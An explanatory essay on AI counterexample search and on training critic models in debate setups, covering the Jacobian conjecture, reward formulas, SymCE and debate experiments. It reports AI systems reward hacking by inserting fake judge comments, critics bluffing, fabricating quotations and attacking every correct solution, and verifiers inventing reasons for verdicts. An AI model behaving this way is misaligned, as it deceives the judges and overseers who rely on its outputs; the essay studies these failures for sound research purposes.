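Adding the second reward helped: on 3,000 statements that the team had held back, models trained with both rewards succeeded at the first attempt about 49% of the time, compared with 43% for models trained on the main reward alone. On 1,058 problems translated into Lean from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained pair solved 222 at the first attempt. The best existing prover solved 127, and DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model, solved 61.

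Most of that improvement came from the prover, the model that writes proofs. Before training, the pair solved 14.1% of the textbook problems. Replacing only the proposer with its trained version raised this to 15.2%, while replacing only the prover raised it to 19.1%. So the study gives stronger evidence that training helps models prove a counterexample works than that it helps them think of one. Lean checks only that some counterexample exists, and the prover sometimes ignored the proposed one and used another.

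A mistake by Li and colleagues shows how easily researchers can search for the wrong thing. In an earlier draft, they asked for a sequence with x(14) ≠ 523, a condition that agrees with the theorem's conclusion, and gave a sequence with x(14) = 0 as a correct answer. They correct the target in the revised paper and thank the reader who noticed the error, but they do not say whether they reran the experiments.

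### Counterexamples to open conjectures

REFUTE and *Learning to Disprove* both use claims that were known, or could be expected, to have a counterexample. Open conjectures are harder, because a critic may spend years looking for a counterexample that doesn't exist. Even so, AI models refuted a series of these conjectures in 2026.

The best known is the Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939. It concerns maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map has an inverse near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first one everywhere.

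On 19 July 2026, as *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) recounts, Levent Alpöge, who would release the Riemann proof four months later, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the AI system Claude Fable. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out. With u standing for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

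$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2\\ f_2 &= y + 3u^2 xz + 3(3u+1)\,xy^2\\ f_3 &= x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2 z) \end{aligned}$$

A judge has to check that the map satisfies the condition of having a constant determinant, and that it has no inverse. A computer algebra program can immediately confirm that the determinant is −2 at every point. The map has no inverse because it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

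At the first point, x = y = 0, so the three formulas reduce to z, 0 and 0. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so u and 3u + 1 are both −1/2. Then f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The terms of f₂ are −3/2, 39/8 and −27/8, which sum to 0, and f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The third point works the same way. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions in November, according to *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (2026).

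A student could check the answer, but the problem stayed open for 87 years, partly because there are so many candidates. Three polynomials of the degrees in Alpöge's map (7, 6 and 4) have 239 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^114 maps to try, and almost none of them has a constant determinant.

Theory had narrowed the search, but not enough. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) notes that mathematicians already knew that no map of degree 2 or less could be a counterexample, and that any counterexample had to send at least two points to the same place. Sergey Pinchuk had also found a map of the real plane that sends at least two points to the same place and has a Jacobian determinant that is never zero, though it is not constant.

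People recognised a more direct clue only afterwards. If a polynomial map can be undone by another, each of its components can serve as a coordinate, and a coordinate never splits into two factors that both contain variables. The third component of Alpöge's map splits into x and 2 − 3xy − x²z. A critic could therefore start from a polynomial that factorises and look for two others that complete it to a map with constant determinant, and any success would refute the conjecture. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) develops this approach. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) uses Alpöge's map to refute a related conjecture.

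Many other conjectures were refuted in the same year. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a guide to the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, includes counterexamples to Hadwiger's conjecture, about how many colours a network needs, and to Irving Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture in algebra. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) collects more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro over a year. Its rules for contributors resemble those that a proposer and critic would fix before a search. The statement must have been public before anyone set out to refute it, its conditions and quantifiers must remain unchanged, and others must be able to verify the result. Sra also reports an alleged violation of the second rule. An AI system claimed to disprove the Connes rigidity conjecture, which concerns a certain kind of group, but the group it used reportedly had an infinite centre,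 which the conjecture does not allow.

### Are errors easier to find than correct answers?

AI models have produced proofs as well as counterexamples, so their success with counterexamples may not show that refuting is easier. Sra treats the asymmetry between refuting and proving as a reason to concentrate AI-assisted search on counterexamples, but also points to successful AI proofs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI models and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous of those results, on the Riemann hypothesis, was a proof.

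Even a full count of proofs and counterexamples would not measure difficulty directly, because the count would also depend on how many of the conjectures are false. Mathematicians tend to conjecture what they have good reason to believe. If only one open conjecture in ten were false, a model equally good at proving and refuting would produce nine proofs for every counterexample.

The successes also don't show how often a search fails, since few people publish the conjectures that their model could not settle. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does report failures, from a test in which five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, one by a counterexample and one by a proof, and the other four models resolved none. Two results are too few to compare refuting with proving, but the 66 failures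 show that one unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence about whether a conjecture is true.

Finding an error is easier than producing a correct answer when errors are common among the cases, as in the midpoint program. It is also easier when a critic can check the steps of an argument separately, because the author has to get every step right and the critic needs to find only one mistake. Finding a gap in a proof of a hard theorem usually takes much less work than proving the theorem.

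Finding an error is harder than producing a correct answer when correct answers are easy to produce and errors are rare. Any competent programmer can write a program that sorts a list. If someone else's sorting program fails on one list in a trillion, finding that list by testing may take far longer than writing a correct program. Many of REFUTE's programs are closer to this case, since they passed many tests before they failed. The Jacobian conjecture is a different case, because answering the question correctly and refuting the claim both required the same map, which nobody had been able to find.

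Finding a counterexample is easier when the critic is told that the claim is false and given a suggestion of where to look. The sum-product conjecture says, roughly, that a large finite set of numbers must have many different pairwise sums or many different pairwise products. Four mathematicians disproved it for the real numbers in 2026, inspired by an earlier AI disproof of a conjecture about points at distance 1 from each other. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) shows that a model already on sale before the human disproof could also disprove it. But a key prompt gave the model the earlier AI disproof and told it to use the same approach to disprove the conjecture. A critic facing a new claim has no such instruction, and the claim may be true.

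One small case was also not enough for that disproof, because the conjecture allows exceptions among small sets. The mathematicians had to show that arbitrarily large sets break it. For claims of this kind, the critic also has to supply a proof, so needing only a counterexample is much less of an advantage.

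## Rewarding the critic without rewarding invented counterexamples

A critic that has searched and found no counterexample can still object. It could send the judge a patient record that does not quite meet the conditions of the statin claim, or allege a gap in a complete proof, and the judge might accept the objection. An objection to a true claim is called a false alarm. A critic that only maximizes its reward will raise false alarms whenever they earn more reward than staying silent.

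### When an objection pays

Suppose that silence earns nothing, an upheld objection earns R, and a rejected one costs F. If the judge will uphold the objection with probability p, the critic's average gain from objecting is

$$pR - (1-p)F$$

This is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{F}{R+F}$$

With no fine (F = 0), any chance of success makes objecting worthwhile, so the critic always objects. With a reward of R = 1 and a fine of F = 3, the critic breaks even at a 75% chance of success. A critic with an 80% chance gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

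*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to AI models that answer exam questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, the penalty for a wrong answer must be t/(1 − t) points to make a model answer only when it is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold.) Without a penalty, "I don't know" is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular AI tests that the paper examines mark answers only as right or wrong, so a model tuned to do well on them may also guess when it acts as a critic. The paper recommends stating the penalty in the instructions. One can then test a critic by changing the fine, F. A critic that takes the fine into account should object less often when F is 9 than when F is 1, and its objections should be right more often.

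The p in the rule is the chance that the judge upholds the objection, which can be high even when the claim is true. Suppose a judge upholds 90% of genuine counterexamples and 30% of invented ones. A fine above 0.43R makes inventing counterexamples unprofitable, and genuine ones remain profitable until the fine reaches 9R. If the judge instead upholds 80% of invented ones, the fine has to exceed 4R, and the critic will then also withhold any genuine counterexample with less than an 80% chance of convincing the judge. If the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart, any fine that deters invented counterexamples will also deter genuine ones.

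### What silence earns

In the simplest debate scheme, a critic loses a point when its objection is rejected, but it loses the same point if it stays silent, because the claim stands. There is therefore no extra penalty for a false alarm, and the break-even point is zero. The same is true whenever rewards are constant-sum, meaning that the two sides' rewards always add up to the same total. F therefore has to be the difference between what the critic gets for a rejected objection and what it gets for saying nothing.

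Another option is to let the critic agree with the proposer and reward it more for agreeing than for a failed objection. This restores the penalty for failed objections, but if most claims are true, the critic can do well by agreeing with all of them without checking, unless someone plants errors for it to find. And if the critic gets extra reward each time the judge accepts a claim it endorsed, both the critic and the proposer gain when the judge accepts a false claim that the critic endorsed.

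A third option is to tell the critic to attack every claim. The critic then never withholds a doubt, but its objection no longer indicates that it believes the claim is false. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, defend this option by comparing the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They use debate to train the proposer and then discard the critic, so a lie by the critic matters only if it makes the proposer worse. Such a lie matters more to someone deciding whether to accept one particular claim, because the ruling is all they get from the debate.

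### A critic trained only on false claims

Zouak and colleagues showed how quickly a critic can stop recognizing that some claims are true. They built their dataset, SymCE, by deleting one condition at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems, which produced 18,262 candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro filtered these and wrote a short Python program for each one to check whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. Each check usually takes about an eighth of a second. The final set has 4,707 conjectures. The team treats them all as false, though it had a confirmed counterexample for only about half. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173.

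The team used this material to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in two stages. The model first learned to imitate 1,000 worked counterexamples. It then practised on 3,506 other conjectures by reinforcement learning, in which the checking program scored each attempt and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The team ran the second stage with two different rewards. An "outcome-only" reward depended on whether the conclusion failed, while a "partial-credit" reward also added credit for each condition the proposed case met.

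The team tested whether the model could still recognise a true claim by giving it 347 true theorems in the same format as the training problems. The correct response to each theorem was that no counterexample exists.

| Stage of training | False conjectures refuted | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% |
| After imitation | 35% | 0% |
| After reinforcement with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
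| After reinforcement with outcome-only reward | 50% | 65% |

Imitation barely improved the model's ability to refute false conjectures, and it left the model unable to accept true theorems. For example, one theorem states that a sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit if the functions converge in a strong enough sense. The model offered the functions x, x², x³ and so on, between 0 and 1, as a counterexample. Their limit does jump from 0 to 1 at the right-hand end, but they don't converge in the required sense. The model had learned to imitate the form of a counterexample but not to check whether it was valid. Its score on true theorems fell to zero in all four training runs, and again when the experiment was repeated with a different model, Gemma-3-4B.

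The starting figure of 27% is misleadingly low because the untrained model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Counting the last "true" or "false" in an unfinished answer raises it to 86%. Under this more lenient rule, the outcome-only model scores 69%, so reinforcement only partly reversed the drop. The drop to zero and the gap of about 31 points between the two rewards appear under both rules.

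The gap is surprising, because the two rewards produced equally good hunters of counterexamples. The explanation lies in what each reward paid for failing and for giving up. These are the payoffs that follow from the published formula:

| Response to a conjecture | Partial credit | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| A valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| A case where the conclusion fails but so does a condition | 0.75 to just under 1.00 | 1 |
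| A case where the conclusion holds | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0 |
| "None" | −0.20 | 0 |
| Something the program cannot read | about −1 | −1 |

Under partial credit, a readable attempt that failed still earned at least 0.30 more than "none". F in the break-even rule was therefore negative, meaning that the critic earned a bonus for being wrong, and objecting had the higher expected reward however poor the chances were. Under the outcome-only reward, a failed attempt and "none" both earned 0, so training did not push the model away from answering "none". Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit, but their experiment does not isolate its effect, because the same reward also deducted 0.30 for giving up. Without that deduction, "none" would have earned 0.10, and a failed attempt would have had a smaller advantage or none.

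The outcome-only reward was not ideal either. It did not penalize wrong counterexamples, and the second row of the table shows that it gave full reward for cases outside the claim, which is like accepting 8 as a refutation of "every odd number above 1 is prime". In tests, about 9% of the outcome-only model's answers were cases outside the claim.

The outcome-only model did better on true theorems, but it gave up on 10% of false conjectures, compared with 2% for the partial-credit model. One of these conjectures gave a formula for the simplest polynomial that has √a + √b as a root, but left out the condition that a is not a square. The partial-credit model refuted it with a = 1 and b = 2, while the outcome-only model answered "none".

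The team left true theorems out of the training data to isolate the effect of the reward. Anyone training a critic for practical use has no reason to do the same.

### Right verdicts for invented reasons

When the claim is "this proof is correct", the critic has to find a flaw in an argument, and a program usually can't check whether the flaw is real. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of this kind, which they call a verifier. It read a proof, listed the problems it found, and gave the proof a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored the same proofs, and the critic earned more the closer it came to their score s:

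$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This formula doesn't depend on the list of problems. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because line 9 omits a case. A critic that gives it 0.5 because of an imaginary division by zero in line 4 still earns the full reward. Over many proofs, such a critic could learn to recognize weak proofs and make up the reasons. Its scores might still be useful, but a judge who relied on its objections would check the wrong lines.

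The team closed this loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems on the list exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the critic's reports to provide training data for it. The critic's new reward was a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the factors multiply, a critic can no longer compensate for invented problems with an accurate score. In the example, the imaginary division by zero would reduce R_meta, and therefore the whole reward, to 0.

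On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's proof scores remained equally accurate. Because the critic had been trained to score well with the meta-verifier, some of the gain may reflect the meta-verifier's errors rather than better reports. However, Shao and colleagues found that the labels their system produced agreed well with expert judgement, and they used those labels in place of human ones in the last two rounds of training. To label a proof, the system collected several reports on it and counted a reported problem only if most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirmed it.

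Models still often reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 expert-annotated, AI-written proofs. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% of the invalid proofs with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis. So about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

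Kong and colleagues also trained two versions of their own critic, one rewarded only for its verdict and the other for its explanation as well. In a final test, the first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%. The difference is in the same direction as in the DeepSeek result, but the test had only 94 proofs, so it amounts to fewer than five of them.

A milder version of the SymCE collapse occurred later in the same project, when the team added hard examples, mostly invalid proofs, to the training data. The critic then rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones, down from 66.1%. To restore the balance, the team had the original models repair some of the faulty proofs and added about 1,200 repaired versions that passed a check by strong models. The critic then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and still rejected 77.0% of invalid ones.

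### Training a proposer and a critic together

The critic faced a fixed set of claims in the experiments so far, but in a full debate the proposer learns too, and both sides learn what persuades the judge. In the paper that Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post describes, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play both roles on competition mathematics problems. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short reply, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team never updated the judge and used the true answers only to measure the results.

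For comparison, the team trained a proposer with the same judge but no critic, which debate researchers call consultancy. This proposer soon learned to increase its reward by fooling the judge rather than by solving the problems. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model exploits mistakes in how its success is measured.

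With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the true answers for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not fall afterwards. A proposer rewarded directly for true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones. The team considers the stability more important than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. Some of that stability might come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the proposer.

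These results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its replies kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because length swayed the judge. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. One would expect this from the break-even rule. Because the reward was constant-sum, the critic lost no more from a rejected objection than from staying silent, and even a false objection had a good chance of succeeding if it was long. The limit lowered that chance, but it also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models, a critic will learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrain it.

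The team told some critics to be an "honest broker" that confirms correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against the solution, but both groups ended up behaving the same way. Early in training the critics often conceded, but by the end they rarely did. They pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, and they also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In preliminary runs, allowing draws and using a critic that was not trained along with the proposer each did about as well as having no critic, or worse.

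Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak, but not when it was stronger. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Critics responded by bluffing, including making up quotations from the proposer's solution. When the proposer could reply, its accuracy came close to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

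The team also tried rewarding the critic based on the answer key, with a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. So the critic could learn to recognise wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge. The team suspects that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway for the critic to learn from its rulings.

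### Why another team's critics learned to bluff

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with less reassuring results. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the four-turn version, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution in its first reply and denounced it in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond. A judge as strong as the debaters slowed this decline but did not prevent it.

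Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how hard the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and they think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. If nearly every solution is correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can usually win only by bluffing. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their critics could gain by looking for mistakes.

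The length of the replies may matter just as much. Wells and colleagues let the critic write up to 768 tokens in a turn, several times what Kenton and colleagues allowed. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, their critics came to dominate the game too. Neither team has tried the other's problems with its own rules, so the cause remains uncertain. In both experiments, a constant-sum reward led the critic to attack correct solutions, but the proposer still improved, presumably because a correct solution remained its best chance of surviving an attack.

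A critic that lies can still be useful for training a proposer, but its objections are a poor guide to whether a given claim is true. How much harm it does depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debates without any training. They found that a critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could after hearing only the proposer, and only if the judge treated the critic's view as a claim to check rather than as testimony to summarise.

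### Choosing a reward and noticing when it fails

The fine F should reflect the harm done by each kind of mistake. If checking a false alarm takes the judge one hour and missing a real counterexample would lead to 20 hours of repairs, an objection is worth hearing when it has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being right, so F should be R/20. For a false claim about a drug's safety, a missed counterexample might do far more harm relative to a false alarm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls penalties based on real harms ideal but impractical for general tests, because the harm varies from one use to another, but someone ruling on a single claim can often estimate it. If the judge upholds more than 1 in 21 invented objections, a fine of R/20 will not deter them, and the first remedy is a better way of checking objections.

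The critic's average reward is a poor guide to whether the scheme is working, because it rises both when the critic finds more errors and when the critic fools the judge more often. To tell these apart, the person setting the reward needs to include some claims known to be true and some known to be false, mixed with the rest so that the critic cannot recognise them.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong | What to try |
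|---|---|---|
| Low fine for rejected objections | The critic objects to most of the claims known to be true | Raise the fine, and state it in the instructions |
| High fine | The critic stays silent on claims known to be false, even when it can find the counterexample | Lower the fine, or make objections easier to check |
| Constant-sum reward | The critic never concedes, and the judge rejects more and more true claims | Limit the critic's length and let the proposer reply; for rulings on single claims, pay more for silence than for a failed objection |
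| Reward for agreeing | The critic agrees with nearly everything, including known false claims | Pay for agreement only on claims whose answer is known |
| Partial credit | Near misses multiply while valid counterexamples do not | Pay only for cases that meet every condition and lack the property |
| Reward for the verdict alone | Verdicts are accurate, but the flaws cited are not in the argument | Make payment depend on a check of the flaw itself |
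| A second model that checks the reasons | Its ratings rise while experts' ratings of the same reports do not | Have experts grade new reports and retrain the checker |
| Word limit | If too loose, length and win rate rise together; if too tight, the judge misses errors that a longer reply would have explained | Test several limits on the known claims |

Most of these problems disappear when a program can fully check a counterexample. The critic can earn R for a case that passes every test, lose F for one that doesn't, and get nothing if it submits no case. The program accepts close to none of the invented counterexamples, so even a small penalty is enough to discourage them. The choices are harder when a person or a model has to decide whether an objection is good.

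## Ruling on a disputed counterexample

Suppose the critic of the statin claim submits the record of a 78-year-old woman whose creatine kinase reached 60 times the laboratory's upper limit, and the proposer rejects it. If the proposer says the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the dispute is about whether the case is real. If the proposer says she was only 74 when she took her first dose, the dispute is about whether the case falls under the claim. The proposer could also accept the blood test and her age but argue that the factory had filled her packet with tablets of ten times the stated strength. The record would then refute the assumption that packets contain what their labels state, rather than the claim about statins.

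The judge needs different evidence for each dispute. A repeat test on the stored sample can show whether the result is real. Her date of birth and the wording of the written claim show whether the claim covers her. To find out about the tablets, someone has to analyse others from the same batch.

### Blaming an assumption

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction O from a theory T, the physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions A, for example that the instruments work:

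$$(T \land A) \Rightarrow O, \quad\text{so}\quad \neg O \Rightarrow (\neg T \lor \neg A)$$

A failed prediction shows only that the theory or one of the assumptions used to derive the prediction is false. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached a laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. At face value, this was a counterexample to the claim that nothing travels faster than light. But the result also depended on the timing equipment, and in 2012 the team found that a loosely connected fibre-optic cable had been delaying a clock signal.

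The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. A judge who allowed this would never uphold an objection. The judge should therefore require the proposer to name the assumption at fault and suggest a way to check it that doesn't rely on the disputed case. The OPERA team, for example, could measure the delay in the cable without any neutrinos. If the proposer can only say that something must have gone wrong somewhere, the judge should disregard the reply.

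Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report this problem with software tests in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A failed test refutes the claim that a program meets its specification only if the test matches the specification. In one task from BigCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, the specification required a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

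The team's AI reviewers found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In an earlier experiment with these exercises, judges had accepted 90% of failing programs after a debate, against 30% when they saw only the answer. The team traced the difference to the faulty tests and wording, so many of the rulings counted as wrong may have been right. The team eventually changed the tests or the specification in 768 tasks and dropped four that it could not repair. Before adopting a new test, it ran the test on a solution known to be good, which checks the assumption without involving the disputed program.

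### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Disputes about whether a case falls under a claim are common even in mathematics. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler had no proof at first, but after checking many solids he wrote that "there can be no doubt that it holds good for any solid". The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold the formula's history as an argument between a teacher and a class.

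The teacher offers a proof in three steps:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This removes one face and nothing else, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so again the total does not change. A single triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

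A pupil could object to step 3 by removing a triangle from the middle of the network. That removes a face but no edges or corners, so the total drops by 1. The objection is sound, but it refutes only the step as stated. The teacher can repair the step by removing triangles from the outside in a suitable order. Lakatos calls such a counterexample local but not global. A judge who upholds an objection to an argument should therefore record that the argument failed, not that its conclusion is false.

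The hollow cube in *Proofs and Refutations*, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside, does refute the conclusion. Its inner and outer surfaces together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

The defender can redefine "polyhedron" to exclude this case, for instance by requiring a single surface. Lakatos called this monster-barring. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) explains that the "monsters" are objects nobody had in mind when proposing the conjecture. The critic can answer with two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) joined along one edge, which give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, so the defender then needs another definition.

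Alternatively, the defender can list exceptions and claim that the formula holds for all polyhedra except those with cavities, those joined along an edge, and so on. But nobody knows whether the list is complete. A cautious defender might restrict the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. That excludes all these counterexamples, but also many solids that obey the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

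The most informative reply is to find the step of the proof that fails and add the condition it needs. Cutting a face out of the hollow cube's outer surface leaves the inner cube intact, so step 1 fails because the rubber can't be stretched into one flat network. The defender can restrict the formula to solids for which step 1 works. This restriction keeps the L-shaped block but excludes the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and a square picture frame (16 − 32 + 16 = 0), which nobody has mentioned yet.

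The new claim is still false. A cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, although it passes step 1. It fails at step 2 because the top face is now a ring, and a line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge does not divide it in two. The defender can again use the failed step to find the missing condition, which is that every such line divides a face.

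### Telling repair from evasion

A change of wording is a repair if the argument for the claim needs the new condition and the condition settles whether the claim covers cases the proposer did not have in mind. To test this, the judge can ask the proposer which step of the argument uses the condition. The judge then gives the new wording to someone who hasn't seen the counterexample and asks them to sort new cases into those the claim covers and those it doesn't. The change is an evasion if nobody can find a step that uses the condition, or if the sorter has to ask the proposer about each case.

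Suppose the woman on statins was also taking an antibiotic that was not on the agreed list of excluded medicines. The proposer replies that the antibiotic blocks the enzyme that breaks down her statin, and excludes all medicines that block it. This is a repair, because the argument for safety depended on normal levels of the drug in the blood, and a pharmacist can apply the new condition to other patients. Excluding "patients with unusually sensitive muscles" would be an evasion if the only sign of sensitive muscles were a bad reaction to a statin.

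Either way, the critic has earned the reward, and the test only helps the judge decide whether the new claim deserves a search of its own. An appeal to a definition can also be legitimate. If the proposer wrote the definition down before the search, the judge should apply it. If nobody did, the judge can look at how the proposer used the word earlier. For example, a proposer who had counted hollow solids as confirming Euler's formula can't exclude them when one of them fails.

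### Judges who check and judges who summarise

A correct objection helps only if the judge examines it properly. In the main experiment of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model, the proposer, answered problems and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. In debates, a critic based on the same model as the proposer decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. In consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

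The team scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the correct verdict had done their own checking.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
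| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The two small differences at the bottom could easily be chance. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage does not explain the pattern. The critic's lead over a judge who saw only the answer fits the pattern better. That lead was clear in the three successful pairings but only 0.7 points in the smaller Qwen pairing, and in the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly behind. The judges in those two pairings also checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise what the critic had written. Since both problems appeared in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. An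 AI reviewer produced the checking rates, and no person verified its work.

The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Exchanges after the critic's first message added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, verdicts after a full debate matched those after a single message from the critic 94% to 99% of the time. The size of the gain depended on how badly the judge did alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the team simplified the judge's instructions, and to 3.3 when it kept the original instructions but used a judge as strong as the debaters. In both cases, scores without a critic rose and scores after debate hardly changed.

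Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which the critic made the difference. The problem asks for a tree, a branching diagram that grows from one root. Each node has a "subtree" consisting of itself and everything below it. Given n nodes and a target s, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if that is impossible. The proposer's program printed "No" if s was below n, but that limit is too low. The root's subtree always contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 nodes contributes at least 1, so the smallest possible total is

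$$n + (n-1) = 2n - 1$$

For n = 3, a root with two children has the smallest total, 5 (3 + 1 + 1), so if s = 3, the right answer is "No". But s passes the program's check for values below 3, so the program continues, prints "Yes" and outputs that tree, whose total is 5.

Without a critic, the judge retraced the three sample inputs and one trivial case and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again, traced n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. The critic's written assessment wrongly listed n = 2 and s = 2 as a case that the program got right, although the smallest total for two nodes is 3.

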